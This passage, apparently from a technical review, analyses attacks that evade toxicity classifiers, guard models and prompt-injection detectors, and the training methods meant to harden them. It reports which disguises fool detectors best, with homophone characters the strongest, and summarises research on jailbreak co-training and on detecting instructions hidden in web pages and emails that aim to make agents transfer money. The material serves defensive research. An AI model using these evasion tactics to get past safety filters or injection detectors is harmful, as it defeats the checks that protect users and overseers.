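Rewriting could still make texts harder to read. If light and heavy rewriting did so equally, the plot would show no trend among the rewrites, even though all of them would be worse than the source. In Meng and colleagues' tests on two commercial detectors, perplexity rose and the GRUEN score fell in all four combinations of detector and dataset. The GRUEN score fell by between 0.05 and 0.14 from starting values of about 0.8. Perplexity is as ambiguous here as it was for StyleShield, but the lower GRUEN scores suggest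 that rewriting did reduce quality.

The amount of rewriting also depended on the texts. The attacker changed only a few words on a set of news articles where the detectors were easy to fool, but on a harder set of answers to questions, it changed how the text was told. A developer who wants a fixed amount of change therefore has to measure it on each dataset.

To compare attackers fairly, Meng and colleagues looked at evasion rates at similar levels of overlap with the source's wording. At some levels, two methods that replace individual words evaded detection more often than GradEscape, but their text was much less readable. A comparison that controlled only for overlap would have favoured those two methods.

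### The cost of disguised spelling

Kang and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of what a toxicity attacker loses by rewriting. They report results after each stage of CITA, including the last, which disguises selected characters. They average the attack success rate (ASR) over seven detectors, counting only toxic texts. Annotators rated naturalness and evasiveness from 1 to 5.

| After which stage | ASR | Naturalness | Evasiveness |
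|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | 59.51% | 3.95 | 3.03 |
| Reinforcement learning | 68.36% | 4.20 | 3.77 |
| Surface rewriting | 69.48% | 3.59 | 4.05 |

Reinforcement learning raised the attack success rate by 8.85 points and naturalness by 0.25. Surface rewriting then raised the attack success rate by another 1.12 points but reduced naturalness by 0.61, leaving the text less natural than after the warm start. The harmfulness rating also fell, from 4.15 to 3.97.

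The annotators seem to have overestimated how much surface rewriting would help attacks evade detection. Their evasiveness ratings rose by 0.74 after reinforcement learning and by another 0.28 after surface rewriting, which is more than a third of the first increase. But surface rewriting raised ASR only about an eighth as much as reinforcement learning did. People may expect altered spelling to confuse a detector, but detectors built on large language models can often still read it.

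The average gain is small, but the gain varies among the four kinds of disguise. Kang and colleagues report separate results for four of the detectors, which missed an average of 64.1% of the toxic texts before any disguise.

| Disguise | Average ASR on four detectors | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Characters that sound alike | 68.1% | +4.0 points |
| Traditional characters mixed with simplified ones | 65.2% | +1.1 points |
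| Nearby characters swapped | 65.0% | +0.9 points |
| Emoji in place of words | 63.6% | −0.5 points |

Most of the gain came from characters that sound alike, and emoji slightly reduced the ASR. A developer could evade detection more often with one kind of disguise than with the average of all four. Kang and colleagues don't report naturalness for each kind, so we can't tell if the most effective disguise also makes the text least natural.

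They also tested surface rewriting at only one strength. Changing fewer characters might keep the replies more natural and preserve much of the gain, but checking this would require testing the same replies with different numbers of altered characters.

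## Using the attacker's outputs to strengthen classifiers

A classifier's developers can label the texts an attacker finds that the classifier misses as toxic and add them to its training data. This helps only if the texts really are toxic, because training on harmless texts labeled toxic teaches the classifier to flag harmless text.

### What a wrong label teaches

Labelling all of an attacker's outputs toxic without checking them can add many wrong labels to a classifier's training data. In the 2023 study by Wen and colleagues, 41% of the final attacker's replies were harmless, as were 79% of replies from the attacker trained only to evade detection.

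If developers label every attacker output as toxic, keeping only the texts that the classifier accepted increases the share of wrong labels, and this share grows as the classifier improves. Suppose 90 of every 100 outputs are toxic and the classifier accepts all 10 harmless ones. If it misses half of the toxic texts, the accepted set contains 45 toxic and 10 harmless texts, and 18% of the labels are wrong. If a better classifier misses only 10% of the toxic texts, the set contains 9 toxic and 10 harmless texts, and 53% of the labels are wrong. Developers who retrain repeatedly therefore need stricter checks in later rounds that the texts are actually toxic.

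Standard training moves the classifier's score for a text towards the share of similar training texts labelled toxic. If the data contains 300 polite replies labelled acceptable and 200 similar ones mislabelled toxic, the score for polite replies moves towards 0.4. At that score, they would still pass a threshold of 0.5 but would be flagged at 0.3.

The reasoning above is based on how classifiers learn. To test it, researchers could train one classifier on checked outputs and another on the same number of unchecked outputs, then compare how often each flags harmless text. Wen and colleagues and Kang and colleagues both had people confirm that the generated texts were toxic, but neither group made this comparison.

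Even with correct labels, a classifier can learn a shortcut. If every chatbot-written text in its training data is toxic, it may treat a chatbot's style as a sign of toxicity. Developers can counter this by adding harmless texts that closely resemble the attacks. To reduce false alarms in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a guard model for AI agents, 74 open language models wrote pairs of risky and benign texts that are hard to tell apart. Harmless replies from an attacker's failed attempts could serve the same purpose if they are labeled correctly, because they share the style and topic of the toxic replies.

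### Retraining on generated texts

Wen and colleagues collected 4,000 toxic replies, half from GPT-3.5-turbo and half from their trained attacker. They added these replies to the BAD dialogues and trained RoBERTa-base on the combined data, using the same small model as the original BAD classifier. As a control, they trained a version without the attacker's replies. The table shows recall, the share of toxic texts that each classifier catches.

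| Training data | BAD test set | GPT-3.5-turbo's replies | Trained attacker's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAD only | 75.15% | 35.91% | 9.84% |
| BAD and GPT-3.5-turbo's replies | 76.31% | 80.11% | 71.58% |
| BAD and both sets of replies | 78.16% | 82.32% | 78.69% |

Most of the classifier's improvement at detecting the attacker's replies came from training on GPT-3.5-turbo's replies, which alone raised recall from 9.84% to 71.58%. Adding the attacker's replies to the training data raised recall by another seven points. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 183 toxic replies, so those seven points amount to 13 replies and could be due to chance. The classifier trained on both sets also had twice as many generated examples. A control with 4,000 replies from GPT-3.5-turbo would have shown whether the attacker's replies helped because they were better training data or only because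 they added more examples.

Recall on the BAD test set rose slightly, so the retrained classifier didn't lose its ability to catch older kinds of toxicity. But Wen and colleagues report no false-positive rate, and a classifier that flagged everything would score 100% in every column. All 4,000 added replies were toxic, so the classifier may have learned to flag the attacker's style rather than toxicity. Their annotators had also identified harmless replies from the same attacker, which would have been suitable for testing this.

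They also tried a remedy that doesn't require retraining. Davinci003, the general-purpose model they used as a classifier, detected missed replies when they added their own analysis of those replies to its instructions. Such an analysis may give away the answer, so this doesn't show that the model would catch new attacks of the same kind.

Kang and colleagues measured accuracy, which counts false alarms as errors. They trained Qwen3-8B on toxic texts from CITA and non-toxic posts from public datasets, and called the resulting classifier CITD. Their strongest control was the same model trained on a mixture of five public datasets, with the same number of examples, label balance and training budget. Each test set contained 1,000 toxic and 500 non-toxic posts.

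| Test set | Accuracy, public mixture | Accuracy, CITD | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 90.80% | 88.80% | −2.0 |
| SWSR | 90.60% | 91.33% | +0.7 |
| SCCD | 84.93% | 93.73% | +8.8 |
| CNTP | 98.53% | 94.53% | −4.0 |
| ToxiCN | 89.27% | 91.47% | +2.2 |
| Average | 90.83% | 91.97% | +1.1 |

CITD's higher average depends entirely on SCCD, a set of cyberbullying posts. Without it, the mixture would average 92.3% and CITD 91.5%. The mixture may have been a weak baseline on SCCD, since a model trained on SCCD alone reached 89.67%. But CITD also beat that model by four points, so the generated texts seem to have helped on SCCD.

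Because two-thirds of the test posts are toxic, accuracy is a poor measure of how often a classifier flags harmless posts. CITD made about 120 errors per test set, so its false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero, if every error was a missed toxic post, to 24%, if every error was a flagged harmless post. A classifier with a 24% false-positive rate would be close to unusable on a platform where most posts are harmless.

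CITD's toxic examples came from a language model and its harmless ones from public collections of posts. A classifier that had learned only to recognise machine-written text would have called nearly all the human-written test posts non-toxic and been right about 33% of the time. CITD clearly learned more than that, but it could still flag too much harmless machine-written text. Kang and colleagues didn't test this separately.

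The attacker also learned from toxic posts in the same five public datasets. Kang and colleagues removed direct overlaps with the test sets, but reworded test posts could still have reached CITD unless the attacker's posts all came from the training portions.

The paper doesn't report how well CITD detects CITA's own texts, so it is unclear whether retraining fixed the weakness the attacker exposed. It also doesn't include a classifier trained on public and generated toxic posts together, which a developer who already had the public data would probably train.

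### Training attacker and defender in turn

A retrained classifier may have new weaknesses that the old attacker's texts don't expose. Neither study trained a fresh attacker to look for them. Co-training looks for new weaknesses repeatedly by updating the attacker and the defender in turn.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, trained a multilingual classifier called DuoGuard in this way. Their attacker, the generator, starts from texts already labelled safe or unsafe and writes several new versions of each in a chosen language. Every version inherits the original's label. The versions that the classifier gets wrong join the training data, and the classifier trains again from scratch. The generator then learns to prefer versions that fooled the classifier over those that didn't. Its reward is

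$$r = -\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})$ is the classifier's probability for the inherited label $y$ of the new text $\tilde{x}$.

This reward has no separate term for validity. Suppose the generator turns an unsafe text into a harmless one, and the classifier correctly gives it only a 2% probability of being unsafe. The generator gets a reward of 3.9, compared with 0.02 for an unsafe version that the classifier catches with 98% confidence. The harmless version counts as a classifier error and, unless a filter removes it, enters the training data labeled unsafe.

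Deng and colleagues give the generator different instructions for safe and unsafe texts to preserve their labels. They also mention data filtering and a step called self-judgment. When the classifier wrongly flags a new version of a safe text, they add that version to the training data as safe, which should reduce false alarms.

Deng and colleagues prove that an idealised form of this training converges to an equilibrium, where neither model can improve by changing alone. The classifier's update in that proof is

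$$p(y \mid \tilde{x}) \propto \int \rho(x, y)\, p_\phi(\tilde{x} \mid x, y)\, dx$$

Here $\rho(x, y)$ is the frequency of the original text $x$ with label $y$, and $p_\phi$ is the generator's probability of turning it into $\tilde{x}$. The classifier's score for $\tilde{x}$ is therefore the fraction of its occurrences that come from unsafe originals. If the generator produces a polite greeting 30 times from unsafe texts and 10 times from safe ones, the classifier gives it a 75% probability of being unsafe. The proof guarantees that training converges, but the accuracy of the labels at that point depends on the quality of the generator's rewrites.

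The smaller DuoGuard model, with half a billion parameters, had an average F1 score more than 20% above guard models of similar size and about 10% above larger ones. F1 penalises false alarms because it combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are unsafe. These comparisons also reflect differences in the original data and the underlying models, so not all of the margin can be credited to co-training.

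Bullwinkel and colleagues used a method called AdvGRPO to co-train an attacker with a chatbot. A judge grades the chatbot's answer instead of labeling the attacker's prompt, which changes the effect of an invalid attack. If the prompt drifts to an unrelated harmless subject and the chatbot answers it, the answer doesn't serve the harmful goal. The chatbot should therefore keep its full reward, though it learns little from the failed attack.

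Bullwinkel and colleagues mixed in harmless requests and rewarded helpful answers to them to keep the chatbot from refusing everything. They also set the reward to zero when the chatbot answered an English request largely in a non-Latin script, because it could otherwise have learned to confuse the judge by switching languages.

In one experiment, researchers trained the same chatbot against attackers of two sizes. On WildJailbreak, adversarial prompts succeeded 85.9% of the time before training, 31.7% after training with the smaller attacker and 21.2% after training with the larger one. The chatbot also refused more of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts that resemble harmful ones. Its refusal rate on these rose from 0.8% to 4.4% with the smaller attacker and 11.2% with the larger one. These figures measure over-refusal, but they don't show how much of it came from invalid attacks, since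 training on valid ones can also make a chatbot more cautious.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran three separate tests of the method's parts. They compared separate normalisation with an ordinary weighted sum, switched between attacker and defender after every step instead of every ten, and started with an untrained attacker instead of a partly trained one. The table gives averages and standard deviations across runs. The first three result columns show how often attacks succeeded, and the last shows how often the chatbot answered questions from XSTest, which are harmless but sound dangerous.

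| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2% | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 22.9 ± 5.8% | 95.6 ± 1.8% |
| Ordinary weighted sum of rewards | 5.9 ± 5.0% | 30.4 ± 14.9% | 27.3 ± 4.3% | 96.8 ± 2.1% |
| Switching after every step | 6.0 ± 1.8% | 22.9 ± 6.6% | 28.2 ± 5.9% | 96.3 ± 1.0% |
| Untrained starting attacker | 7.1 ± 1.5% | 32.1 ± 16.9% | 29.4 ± 6.0% | 96.9 ± 1.0% |

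The full method had the lowest average attack rate on all three sets, but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The clearest difference is on HarmBench, where the rate rose from 4.9% to 7.1% when training started with an untrained attacker, and even that is based on only three runs of each version. Bullwinkel and colleagues plausibly suggest that because an untrained attacker seldom succeeds, the chatbot gets nearly the same reward for all its answers and has little to learn from.

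Their attacker increasingly relied on a narrow set of framings. Two techniques meant to keep its word choices varied didn't prevent this, and one of them stabilised the randomness of the wording without changing the dominant strategy. This narrowness may explain why the chatbot improved less on DAN, a set of jailbreaks in a different style. Training against the larger attacker cut the success rate from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN, but from 23.7% to 1.7% on another set, WildGuardTest. A classifier co-trained with such an attacker could likewise learn to recognise a few tactics well and remain weak against others.

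### Training against shifts in embedding space

Developers can also harden a detector without generating any text. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) does this for CAD, a detector that protects AI agents from instructions that attackers hide in web pages, emails and other untrusted material, such as an instruction to transfer money. CAD checks each sentence and removes any that it classifies as malicious before the agent reads the text.

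CAD represents each sentence with its own embedding and a second one that measures how much the embedding of the user's request and the whole document changes when the sentence is left out. A small network turns these into a probability that the sentence is malicious. When the detector didn't use the surrounding document, the agent completed 16.7% of the tasks in AgentDyn, a test set of complex workflows, compared with 36.7% with the full detector. CITA's detectors received each reply without its context, so adding that context might improve them too.

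For adversarial training, the researchers take the representation $x$ of a malicious sentence and look for a small shift $\delta$ that makes the network's error as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(x+\delta),\, 1\big)$$

Here $g_\theta$ is the network, $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss and 1 is the label for malicious. The limit $\epsilon$ prevents any number in the representation from changing by more than a quarter of the average absolute value in its embedding. One gradient calculation gives an approximate answer, and the network then trains to label the shifted point malicious.

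Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik acknowledge that the shifted point may not correspond to any real sentence. They chose the method because nobody can search every way of phrasing an instruction, and because training on an existing set of adaptive attacks could overfit the detector to that set. They expected the shifts to be a useful signal even if unrealistic. If the shifts are useful, developers could also borrow other techniques from research on adversarial examples, including some that may offer certified robustness.

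For comparison, they trained other versions on real paraphrases. A language model rewrote each malicious instruction in seven styles, without feedback from the detector. They then tested all versions with an attacker that rewrote its instructions over six rounds and learned after each attempt whether it had worked. The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack, and how many of these adaptive attacks succeeded. The weight is the share of the training loss that comes from adversarial examples.

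| Adversarial examples | Weight | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks succeeding | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Embedding shifts | 0.005 | 57.7% | 6.6% | 26.3% | 8.1% |
| Embedding shifts | 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| Embedding shifts | 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrases | 0.005 | 57.1% | 6.6% | 26.7% | 8.3% |
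| Paraphrases | 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| Paraphrases | 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The shifts worked about as well as the paraphrases, although the paraphrases often kept the agent slightly more useful. With both, heavier training stopped more attacks but also made CAD remove harmless sentences that the agent needed. With paraphrases at a weight of 0.1, the agent completed no AgentDyn tasks.

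Results differed greatly between types of task, which the averages don't show. With paraphrases at a weight of 0.05, the agent still completed 56% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the same share as before, and no attack succeeded. On the travel tasks, completion fell from 50% to 12%.

Part of the loss on AgentDyn may come from extra training rather than from the adversarial examples. Even at a weight of 0.001, completion fell to about 27% and slightly more attacks succeeded than before. All versions received extra rounds of training except the one with a weight of zero. A control with the same extra training but no adversarial examples would show whether those rounds caused the drop.

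Shifting embeddings can also produce invalid examples. A shift can move a malicious sentence's representation into a region occupied by harmless sentences, and training on it then teaches the detector to flag those harmless sentences. Roth and colleagues' question about finding a college showed how close two texts with different correct labels can be. A person can't read a shifted embedding to correct its label, as they could with generated text.

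For the same reason, developers can't learn from this training which texts their detector misses. The training strengthens the detector but produces no examples that would show whether it performs poorly on sarcasm, unusual spelling or a particular topic. Developers also can't tell whether a real attacker could produce any of the points the detector was trained on. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik still needed an attacker that wrote real sentences to find out how well their own training had worked.
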